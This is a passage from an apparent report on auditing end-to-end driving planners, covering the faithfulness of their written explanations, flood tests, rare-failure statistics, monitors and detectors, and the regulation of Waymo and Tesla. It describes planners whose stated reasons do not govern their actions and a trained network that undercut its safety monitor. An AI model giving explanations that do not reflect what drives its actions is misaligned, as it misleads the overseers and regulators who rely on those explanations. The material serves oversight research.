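AutoVLA and ORION needed some text to be present, but its meaning had little effect on their planning. Meaning did affect the path Alpamayo 1.5 chose, yet deleting its sentence changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did. This suggests that in ordinary driving the planner would usually choose much the same path without the sentence.

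Manalu and colleagues call the link weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh because blanking the cameras removes nearly everything the planner knows about the road. An average change in metres is also a poor measure of whether the planner chooses to stop or go on, because a small change in the first few seconds may be the start of a stop.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber found a stronger effect in *VLADriveBench*. They inserted false reasons while Alpamayo 1.5 drove along an empty simulated road. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal with text about a car ahead, and 14.9 metres less with text about a pedestrian. On another road, the planner kept getting stuck after writing about speed bumps and animals that were not there. It completed the route every time once the team inserted an instruction to accelerate.

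The simulated images looked unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakened its vision, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as upper limits. They also found that the text has less influence when a hazard is easy to see. Floodwater is often hard to see, so a false sentence about it might do more harm than one about a lorry in plain view.

ORION gave the opposite result. Its stated intentions matched its driving better than Alpamayo's in most situations, but the match did not come from the meaning of the words. When the team inserted a passage that had accompanied braking, the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres. The reduction was 0.43 metres when the team shuffled the words into nonsense and 0.85 metres when it repeated the single word "depicts". An auditor who checked only whether words and actions agreed would have wrongly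 favoured ORION.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report a case that conflicts with Uber's finding. They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and the model's path did not change. But they did this in only one scene, where the visual evidence may have been strong enough to override any text.

Most of their study uses words in another way, to question the planner. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, although answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong. Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and error in the planned path was only −0.1. With 13 models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction,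 but the result gives a regulator no reason to treat correct answers as evidence of good driving.

### Changing the scene

Faithful reasoning should also change when its stated cause is removed. Manalu and colleagues tested this on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They used an image editor to remove the object that each planner had named as its reason, then had the planner write its reasoning and plan again, with between 104 and 164 objects per model. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, so the planners were not just repeating a stock phrase about it.

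The planned path did not always change when the written explanation did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated an explanation that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the team edited the scene, the explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

The team then checked unedited scenes in which the planner's text stated a move to the left or right. Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings.

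Part of Alpamayo's poor result may come from the measure, which uses only the end of the path. A car that nudges left around a cone, as stated, and then returns to the middle of its lane might still end slightly to the right. But the measure could not explain why a path would stay the same when the stated direction reverses.

### Has training closed the gap?

Alpamayo 1.5 is the clearest attempt so far to bring a planner's words and actions closer together, and NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to do it. Manalu's team at KAIST and a team at Uber both found that its text influenced its actions more than Alpamayo-R1's text did, and Uber's team measured effects three to five times as large.

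The new rewards may not explain why the two models behave differently. Manalu and colleagues describe the models as differing only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues say that version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data. NVIDIA's fact sheet also lists a newer underlying model. To isolate the effect of the rewards, someone would have to train the same network with and without them and repeat the edits.

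Song and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their own planner without success. Their rewards covered accuracy and answer format but not whether the reasoning agreed with the path, so the planner could earn them by relying more on its recent motion.

A stronger link between a planner's text and its path is also not always safer. If the planner wrongly describes water as shallow, a strong link will carry that mistake into its driving. A planner that ignored its own text might still stop because of what its cameras recorded.

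### Testing "shallow water, proceed slowly"

Suppose a VLA approaches a flooded dip, writes "shallow water, proceed slowly", slows down and drives in. The sentence could have caused that choice, or it could be a correct description that had no effect on the choice, or a plausible phrase that the planner learned from annotators. None of the published tests includes a flood, but an auditor who could run the planner could adapt them.

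One experiment changes the words and keeps the images fixed. The auditor first reinserts the planner's own sentence, which should leave the path unchanged. Uber's team used this step to check that inserting text had no effect by itself. The auditor then tries three replacements: "deep water, stop", a paraphrase of the original sentence, and a shuffled version of "deep water, stop". If the planner stops only for the unshuffled "deep water, stop", the meaning of the words affects its choice.

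The sentence contains both a reason and an instruction, so the auditor should also change them separately. If the car still drives in after "deep water, proceed slowly" but stops after "shallow water, stop", it is following the instruction regardless of the stated depth, so the stated reason is not why it went on. The published edits do not separate the two effects, because they changed the decision, often along with its reason.

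The other experiment changes the depth of the water and lets the planner write a new sentence. The auditor could film the same dip under 5, 20 and 60 cm of water, with a kerb or post in view to show the depth. A description based on the footage should change as the water rises, but a phrase learned from annotators might not. Combining the two experiments gives four possible results.

| | Changing the words changes the path | Changing the words does not change the path |
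|---|---|---|
| The words change with the depth | Cause based on the actual water | Correct but idle description |
| The words stay the same at every depth | Learned phrase that steers the car | Learned phrase with no effect |

A learned phrase can therefore also determine how the car drives. This is the most dangerous of the four results, because the same sentence would send the car into any flood. To confirm that a description does not affect the driving, the auditor can raise the water to 60 cm while keeping the text at "shallow water, proceed slowly". If the car stops anyway, it is responding to the images.

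A sentence can accurately report a planner's judgment even when that judgment is wrong. Planner A might write "shallow water" because that matches its low estimate, and the auditor could then find the fault directly from the text.

Planner B, which overestimates the danger from a lorry behind, is harder to catch. If it wrote only "proceed slowly through water", its explanation would be true but would omit the real cause. The auditor could find that cause by ablating the lorry, as in section 5. Manalu and colleagues removed only objects that the planner had named, so their method would miss the lorry's influence. The default cameras on Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5 face forwards and to the sides, so the lorry would not appear in those versions' input.

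### How explanations affect the people who read them

A faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the reader judge the planner better. An explanation can make people more comfortable with the car without improving their judgement, or it can improve how they respond but make them less comfortable.

In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) ran a driving simulator experiment with a car that could brake by itself. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when the message gave both the action and the reason, but this also increased their negative feelings. Designers who relied on drivers' preferences would therefore have chosen a less safe message.

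Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested explanations that contained errors in a simulated driving study with 232 participants. The errors lowered people's comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanations, and their ratings of how well the car drove, even though the driving was identical. The participants were judging the driving partly by the explanations. This would be a serious problem in an audit, because a fluent explanation may make the same driving look better.

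Both studies concerned drivers or passengers, not safety assessors. Assessors might be more sceptical, but they would also have a harder task, because they must predict what the planner will do at floods they have not seen. A suitable experiment would show assessors recordings of several planners and give half of the assessors the planners' written reasons as well. Each assessor would then predict whether the car would stop at each of several new floods and state how confident they are. If the reasons raised confidence from 60% to 85% while the share of correct predictions stayed at 60%, they would have made the audit worse.

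Current training makes this experiment more urgent. NVIDIA now rewards the planner for explanations that score highly with AlpaJudge, a model it calibrated against human judgements. This should produce reasons that people rate highly, but in the tests of Alpamayo-R1, rewarding explanation quality without also rewarding consistency made the explanations a worse guide to the path.

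## Theoretical limits on auditing a statistical model

Four general arguments from statistics and machine learning suggest that an auditor could apply every method described so far and still misjudge how a planner will treat the next flood. They concern changed conditions, rare failures, planners that the usual tests cannot tell apart, and limited access.

### A correct estimate in the wrong conditions

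A planner is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. If it gives each of many water patches a 0.0005 probability of being impassable, about 1 in 2,000 of them should be. In section 1, Planner A's 0.0005 was wrong. Suppose instead that it was right in training, where 1 in 2,000 patches that looked like this one were impassable. In a flash flood, 1 in 5 is impassable, but the water looks the same. Planner A still outputs 0.0005, which is 400 times too low. If the penalty for entering impassable water is 1,000, the expected penalty for going on is 200 rather than the 0.5 that A calculates, so it drives in when it should stop.

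This argument assumes that the planner learned its probabilities from past frequencies, that those frequencies have changed, and that nothing in the sensor data reveals the change. If so, an auditor who inspects the network will find no error, because the estimate is correct for the training data. A probe for depth would also fail, because the cameras recorded no clue to depth. The auditor needs facts from outside the planner, such as measured depths or a count of how many such patches are impassable in flash floods.

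The correction is easy if the new frequency is known. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that statisticians have methods for adjusting estimates when base rates change. In this example, the odds that a patch is impassable rise from 1 to 1,999 in training to 1 to 4 in the flood, a factor of about 500. Multiplying A's odds by that factor raises its probability estimate from 0.0005 to 0.2. But the car has to detect that it is in a flash flood, and the storm that trapped a Waymo in Atlanta arrived before any advisory. The correction also assumes that impassable water looks as it did in training.

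It is hard to guess which changes will matter. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) predicted vehicles' paths by assuming constant speed and heading, then added a margin wide enough to contain the true path 90% of the time. A margin calibrated on straight driving contained only 66.9% of the paths of turning vehicles. Moving from Boston to Singapore changed the required margin only from 23.9 to 23.7 metres, though a regulator would be more likely to worry about that change.

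Recalibrating on ordinary data doesn't fix overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. For one model, the calibration error on cloudy images was 0.400 before recalibration on clear images and 0.403 afterwards. The choice of method still matters, because a different type of classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, though some remained.

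### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A planner that can recognise unfamiliar conditions and stop or ask for help does not need the right probability for a flash flood. Researchers usually measure how well a detector recognises unfamiliar scenes by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

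In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) built a detector that flags unfamiliar scenes for networks that predict how road users will move. They trained an add-on that takes the first half of a movement the car has already observed and predicts the second half. Since the car has recorded the second half, the method can calculate how much the add-on's internal signals would have to change for the prediction to match it. A large change marks the scene as unfamiliar. On test data with cities and weather absent from training, the detector's AUROC was 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method.

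That is an improvement, but still far from what a car needs. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 71% that raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar scenes would catch only about 6% of unfamiliar ones. This detector also scores the movements of road users, so standing water on an empty road might not affect its score.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors have errors that no tuning can remove. These detectors measure whether a network's internal features are unusual or its answer is uncertain, not whether the input is new. The researchers trained a network to distinguish aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks also describe dogs, and a feature-based detector had an AUROC of only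 53.7%. Similarly, a planner that learned to separate wet tarmac from dry may never have needed features that separate deep water from shallow.

A planner also does not always fail in the scenes that are unfamiliar to it. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) used novelty scores to predict when VAD, an end-to-end planner, would stray more than two metres on average from the human driver's path or cause a collision that the human avoided. The AUROC was 50.0% for scores from camera features and 52.6% for scores from the planner's internal overhead view, which is little or no better than chance. Novelty scores were more useful for predicting errors in another network, which draws lane maps, with an AUROC of up to 72.9%. Both tests used ordinary recordings, so a detector that misses routine errors might still react to an unusual hazard such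 as a flood.

If dangerous water produces the same sensor readings as harmless water, no detector that uses only the car's sensors can tell them apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that monitors also use contextual data, which for floods could include rain radar and river gauges. This is the best reply to the argument, because contextual data could reveal the change that the argument assumes is undetectable.

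A map could do the same. Malone and colleagues returned to four of their five flood sites around Brisbane when the roads were dry, so that others could develop detection methods that use maps. If a map of the dry road's height shows that the edge of the water is 60 cm above the lowest point of the dip, the water there is 60 cm deep, however shallow it looks. The car would need its exact position, which is harder to determine in a flood. Eight methods that recognise places from images were right every time on the dry roads, but their accuracy on the flooded ones was 5 to 18 percentage points lower on average. Satellite positioning could make up for this loss of accuracy, but the map would still be wrong if the flood had washed away part of the road.

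Estimating depth from camera images is another option. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) does this with a vision-language model, but the model handles only still images and needs more computing power than cars typically carry.

### Why rare failures need so many trials

If a planner fails at a fraction p of floods, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect record therefore makes high failure rates implausible. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

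(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 thus takes about 3,000 flood encounters without a failure. If one encounter ends in failure, the number rises to about 4,700.

Good planners can easily fail this test. A planner that mishandles 1 flood in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure.

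Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the L.A. Times. If 1 trip in 50,000 (an invented figure) involved deep water on a fast road, the company would need almost six years at that rate to collect 3,000 encounters.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than about one death per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) summarises this as 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph for 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Waymo had driven 170 million driverless miles by May 2026, so a fleet can now collect evidence on that scale, but only by operating on public roads. The total also combines many software releases, and so few of the miles involve floods that an excellent overall record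 could hide a serious fault in how the planner judges water.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 encounters come from 30 storms, and all encounters in the same storm turn out alike, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts independence, confidence in a car's safety can eventually fall as failure-free miles accumulate, but can approach certainty when the record includes some failures. A very long perfect record may mean that the car is safe, or that the trials keep repeating the same easy case.

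A simulator can produce 3,000 floods quickly, but they are useful only if the water is realistic and the scenarios cover the right variations. On real roads, the best approach is to limit how many floods the cars meet while there is little evidence that the planner handles them safely. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose extending a new system's operation in stages as its safe record grows. After 100 encounters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, so even at that rate the next ten encounters would produce an average of 0.3 failures. After 1,000 without a failure, the company could allow 100 more at the same risk. Staging limits the harm if the planner is unsafe, especially if the first cars are empty, but it does not prove that the planner is safe at the start.

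### When old evidence covers new software

Standard methods treat any change to a system as invalidating earlier evidence, so evidence of safe operation must be gathered again after each software release. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that the old record can still be used if the assessor can justify believing that, however safe the old release was, the new one is at least as safe with probability φ.

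Adding an independent emergency brake is a good example. If nothing else changes and the brake itself causes no crashes, the new car can fail only where the old one would also have failed. With an enormous failure-free record for the old release, and n failure-free encounters for the new one, the assessor can then have a confidence of at least

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

that the new release meets the required failure rate, r. Here ε is a stricter rate that the assessor already had some confidence in both releases meeting.

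Before any new encounters, n is 0 and the formula reduces to φ. An assessor who is 90% sure that the update did no harm therefore cannot use the old record to justify more than 90% confidence in the new release, even if that record covers a billion miles. If r is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, this assessor would need about 830 new flood encounters to reach 95% confidence. An assessor with no old record, who starts out 80% sure that the new release meets ε, would need about 1,730. Both figures are below 3,000 because these methods also use the assessor's earlier beliefs as evidence, which a regulator might not accept.

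Similar methods apply when the software stays the same but conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replace about 120 in summer, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Nobody could be that confident that flooded roads are no more dangerous than dry ones, so a good record on dry roads cannot replace flood encounters in this way.

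*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) doubts that data from earlier versions can support any claims about new machine-learning software, because nobody can explain the models well enough. An experiment in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022) supports this doubt. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli trained a network to drive in a simulator and paired it with a separate monitor that brakes when a crash is close. The table compares an earlier and a later stage of training in heavy traffic.

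| | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of these crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

After further training, the network had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor, but the network and monitor together had 18% more. The network had apparently learned to avoid the kinds of crashes the monitor was good at preventing. The simulated car was far worse than any real robotaxi, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Waymo also has a separate layer that checks its planner's paths, so a regulator would need to test the two together after each release.

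Old evidence therefore carries over best when the company can show that a change has a limited effect. For example, if the company lowers the threshold in section 6's rule about untraversable water from 0.001 to 0.0005, the car still stops everywhere it stopped before, and in some other places. Its record of staying out of deep water still counts, but its record on rear-end collisions may not, because it now stops more often. If the company instead retrains the network that produces the estimate, the car may no longer stop in some places where it stopped before.

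### Planners that pass the same tests

Two planners can do equally well in testing and still behave differently at a flood. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this is a general problem. They trained the same models several times, changing only the random starting values. The resulting models scored similarly on standard tests but differed more in conditions the tests left out, such as images from a type of retinal camera absent from the training data.

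The problem arises because the test data omit some situations, many networks fit the data, and training settles on one of them partly by chance. Suppose two planners make the same choice in all 10,000 test scenes. By the 3/n bound, they disagree in less than about 0.03% of similar scenes. But if only 1 scene in 100,000 contains a flood, they could disagree in every flood scene without exceeding that limit.

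Newer planners do not reliably handle unfamiliar hazards better. When Luo and colleagues inserted hazards into real scenes, ST-P3, from 2022, entered the danger area least often, at 78%, and DrivoR, from 2026, entered it most often, at 92%. This is only indirect evidence of underspecification, because the team did not choose planners with equal scores on ordinary driving.

One reply to the problem of underspecification is that an auditor has to judge only the network in the cars, not every network that training might have produced. If that network stops in a realistic flood test, it does not matter that another with the same general score would have driven into the water. Underspecification still makes it unsafe to rely on general scores, or to assume that a finding about one release holds for the next.

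Developers could also use disagreement between models to find hazards that nobody had thought to list. They could train ten copies of a planner with different random starting values and run them all on a large collection of unlabelled scenes. Where the copies disagree, the training data probably did not determine the choice, and testers should look more closely. This method would miss a fault that all ten copies share, for instance if each had learned to stop for barriers but not for water.

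### What each level of access allows

Only someone with the training data and a lot of computing power can train those ten copies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor's conclusions depend on their access to the system, and that submitting inputs and observing outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. The table applies their distinctions between types of access to the case of floods.

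| Access | What an auditor could do | What the auditor still could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Find the depth at which the planner switches to stopping, and vary the traffic behind | Which internal signals produced the choice |
| Internal signals | Remove the signal for a lorry, probe for depth, replay an incident | Why the network learned its trade-offs |
| Training data and documents | Count the floods in training, read the rewards, retrain the planner | How often such water is impassable in new conditions |

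Later proposals match the depth of access to the purpose of the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) starts with audits of a few weeks that rely mainly on queries. Higher levels add staff interviews, unredacted safety cases and partial access to internals over months, then full internal access over several years. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that queries and minimal information might be enough to evaluate a minor update to an existing model. Both proposals are for general-purpose AI models. A car regulator should be wary of the exception for minor updates, because Waymo traced its school bus fault to a single software release.

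*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for queries. It treats them as the minimum for any audit and points out that their results, unlike documents, are certain to reflect how the system behaves in practice.

Advani and colleagues found that access to a planner's internal signals can help less than expected in predicting its failures. A probe that read VAD's internal planning signals predicted failures with an AUROC of 84.4%. A monitor that received only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path reached 90.0%, and adding the internal signals to it gave 89.0%. The monitor's advantage may partly reflect the fact that the planned path is part of the definition of failure. However, internal signals also gave no clear benefit in predicting contact with the edge of the road, which depends on map data that the monitor did not have. The probes were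 simple, so a more powerful method might still extract something useful from the internal signals.

However, a monitor can predict a failure without explaining it. It could correctly warn that both Planner A and Planner B are about to drive into deep water without showing which fault each one has. If a regulator only wants to know when to take a car off the road, queries and outputs may be enough. Checking whether a remedy changed the part at fault will often require access to the model's internals. At every level of access, an auditor must check any explanation the company supplies against the model that runs in its cars.

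### Which limits also apply to human drivers

Most of these limits also apply to human drivers, so they are a poor reason to call learned planners less open to inspection than people. A driver who has crossed many harmless puddles can misjudge a flash flood that looks the same. No examiner watches a learner deal with 3,000 floods, and two people with identical driving-test results may behave differently at a flooded road. Examiners also cannot read a driver's internal signals, whereas an auditor with access to a network can run it on the same flood thousands of times, removing one object at a time.

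Learned planners do have some disadvantages compared with human drivers. People know things about water that they did not learn from driving, such as how hard it is to stand in a fast stream, and a planner may have no equivalent. A software release can also change the judgement of thousands of cars within days, which does not happen to licensed drivers.

Cars running the same planner share its errors, which is their most important difference from cars with human drivers. Suppose that 100 cars reach the same water during a storm. If each has a human driver with an independent 2% chance of misjudging it, about two will drive in. If all 100 run one planner with a 2% chance of misjudging water of that appearance, the average over many storms is also two. But in 49 storms out of 50 no car drives in, and in the other one all 100 could. The planner's average crashes per mile might look better than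 that of human drivers until that storm came. The company can reduce the damage by stopping the whole fleet when the first car gets into trouble, which nobody can do with human drivers.

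## What regulators require and what their decisions rest on

Regulators can also take a whole fleet off the road. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Seven months earlier the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved a supervised driving system from Tesla for use on ordinary roads. Neither agency has said it examined how a network weighs one danger against another, and the law in most places does not require regulators to do so.

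### The rules in late 2026

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use, as RDW pointed out when explaining its Tesla decision. The federal regulator, NHTSA, therefore does not approve an ADS in advance. It receives crash reports under a 2021 standing order and can open investigations and order recalls. Its request to Waymo about school buses shows that it can ask why a car acted as it did, but it asks only after something has gone wrong.

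California also requires a permit, and under rules the state adopted in April 2026, a robotaxi company must first test for 50,000 miles across its intended operating scope, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. Even if no failures occur over that distance, the 3/n bound from section 8 implies only that they happen less than about once in 17,000 miles, and the test cars might never encounter deep water on a fast road.

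The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The description must cover functional safety (what happens when a part fails), the safety of the intended function (what happens when every part works but the design is inadequate), AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. Misjudging a flood would fall under the safety of the intended function or AI safety. The DMV receives a description of the case and the evidence, so it may not see the evidence itself unless it uses its power to ask for more. It can consult outside experts but does not have to.

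Applicants for a driverless permit also submit a year of collision reports, along with records of certain braking events and of cases in which a car became immobilised. These would reveal many needless stops and stuck cars, but would probably not include a car that drove through dangerously deep water and came out undamaged.

One provision does cover causes, requiring a truck company that counts testing in other states to describe every factor that led to a system failure there. But "system failure" here means a malfunction. Planner B, which overrates the danger of stopping, does not malfunction when it drives into a flood, because it is working as it was trained to.

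In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two texts on driverless systems. The first, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Regulation No. 185, suits countries that approve vehicles in advance. The second is a Global Technical Regulation for a wider group that includes the United States and Canada. Each country must complete its own rulemaking before it can enforce the second text, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. The firm expects broader implementation in 2027.

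Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The draft required an ADS to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and made the manufacturer's safety management subject to audit, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

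This approach has an advantage for novel hazards because a safety case obliges the manufacturer to argue that it has looked for dangers missing from any fixed list of tests. However, an auditor who finds a good process for identifying hazards has not shown that the planner handles any particular one. The motoring federation FIA expressed a similar reservation in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calling the rules a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology".

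Since 2022, the EU has had its own regulation for driverless systems, combining an audit of the manufacturer with tests and in-service reporting. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the UN's. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail depends on later regulations. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help open the way for deployment in Britain. China admits automated cars through pilot schemes. A national programme that began in 2023 requires checks on manufacturers' safety processes and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. A Chinese standard on data recorders took effect in January 2026.

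| Rules | Recorded data | Audited safety case | Scenario tests | Reports from service | Explanation of individual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | No general rule for an ADS | No | No | Yes: crashes | Only on request in an investigation |
| California | Yes: sensor data before a collision | Partly: the DMV reviews a description | No set scenarios: 50,000 test miles | Yes | No general duty, but the DMV can ask for more information |
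| EU, driverless systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No general duty |
| UN texts of June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes: virtual, track and road | Yes | No general duty |
| UK, once the Act is in force | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | On demand: officials can require information and interviews |
| China, pilot schemes | Yes | Partly: checks on the company's processes | Yes | Yes | No general duty |

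The last column is the weakest everywhere. Where regulators can get an explanation, they have to ask for it and know enough about the system to ask the right question.

### California's freeway order

In its public statement on the order, the DMV cited what Waymo's cars did on the road. Three had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the car on Interstate 280 had apparently tried to pass the highway patrol vehicle holding back traffic. The DMV's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that these incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", which had followed similar incidents on 18 May. The department concluded that driverless freeway operation was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present in the closures.

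None of this concerns how the cars' software makes decisions internally. The DMV did not say whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them but gave something else priority, and Waymo also left this open in its June recall. The department may know more than it has published, but it did not need to know the cause to act. Cars that kept entering construction zones after a remedy were dangerous whichever fault they had, and keeping them off freeways protects workers in either case.

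The cause of the incidents matters more when Waymo asks to return to freeways. The restriction stays until the company shows effective corrective action, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV has not published a threshold that this evidence must meet.

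A clean driving record would take a long time to collect. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. By the same 3/n reasoning, the DMV would need about 109 days without an entry, at the same volume of freeway driving, to be 95% confident that a new release had cut that rate by 90%, to 1.1 entries in 40 days. But the order forbids driverless freeway trips. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing with specialists behind the wheel. If those cars drove a tenth as far each day, collecting the same evidence would take about three years.

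The DMV will therefore have to accept weaker evidence or a different kind of evidence. Waymo could stage closures on a track or in a simulator. If its cars entered none of about 300 varied closures, the highest plausible failure rate would fall to about 1%. Which closures to stage depends on why the cars enter them. If logs showed that the cars missed closures without cones, testers could concentrate on those. If the cars recognised the closures but entered them to avoid fast traffic coming from behind, a test on an empty road would not reproduce the problem.

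Waymo argues in its defence that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also reports that an analysis of federal data found Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Both points are fair, but a good average can hide one serious fault, as section 8 explained. A regulator that relied on the crash rate to reveal such a fault would not detect it until a car hit a road worker.

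### How RDW assessed Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved a system then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It is driver assistance, not an ADS, because the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's primary means of managing risk. RDW therefore had to decide whether the software and an attentive driver were safe together, which is an easier question than whether the planner alone would judge a flood well.

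European law did not allow hands-free driving of this kind on city streets, so Tesla needed an exemption for new technology. Applicants must show that the technology is at least as safe as existing rules require. Traficom notes that some of the individual exemptions were needed because current law does not fully fit an end-to-end system, which has no separate functions for an authority to approve.

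According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing over more than 18 months, on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. Its staff checked that Tesla's data was complete and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of the usual once a year.

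This is a substantial assessment, but RDW has not published the test scenarios, pass marks or results, or said whether anyone examined the network's internal signals. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026).

RDW compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. If Tesla's own test drivers supervised the test vehicles, as they did in Finnish trials, the drivers may account for some of any difference in safety. The distance driven is also short for measuring rare events. Even if no crashes occurred in 1.8 million kilometres, that would show only that they happen less than about once in 600,000 kilometres.

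By June, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". That lowers the bound on the incident rate to about one in 8 million kilometres, but RDW does not define a relevant incident. The distance also includes every occasion when a driver noticed and corrected a mistake. An auditor of the planner would learn more from those interventions than from the absence of crashes.

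RDW bases its main safety claim on driver monitoring, not on the planner. In April, RDW said the system was safer than other driver assistance because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In June, it changed this to "at least as safe", again citing the monitoring.

Tesla had meanwhile sent regulators misleading statistics. Kirkham and Mannes, in *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, report that the company compared its own cars' rate of crashes severe enough to deploy airbags with an American rate that included much milder crashes. RDW replied that it does not rely on marketing claims. Norway's road authority said the Dutch data it had reviewed was less favourable to the cars than Tesla's published figures, which gives RDW's reply some support. RDW evidently obtained better evidence than the marketing material, but the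 public cannot see it.

### What other authorities objected to

Most of the official objections concerned speed. Drivers could set Tesla's system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. The Swedish Transport Administration wrote that EU members should vote against approval unless Tesla removed this option, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). France also objected to speeding and doubted that the system did enough to keep drivers attentive, while Germany objected to the system's name.

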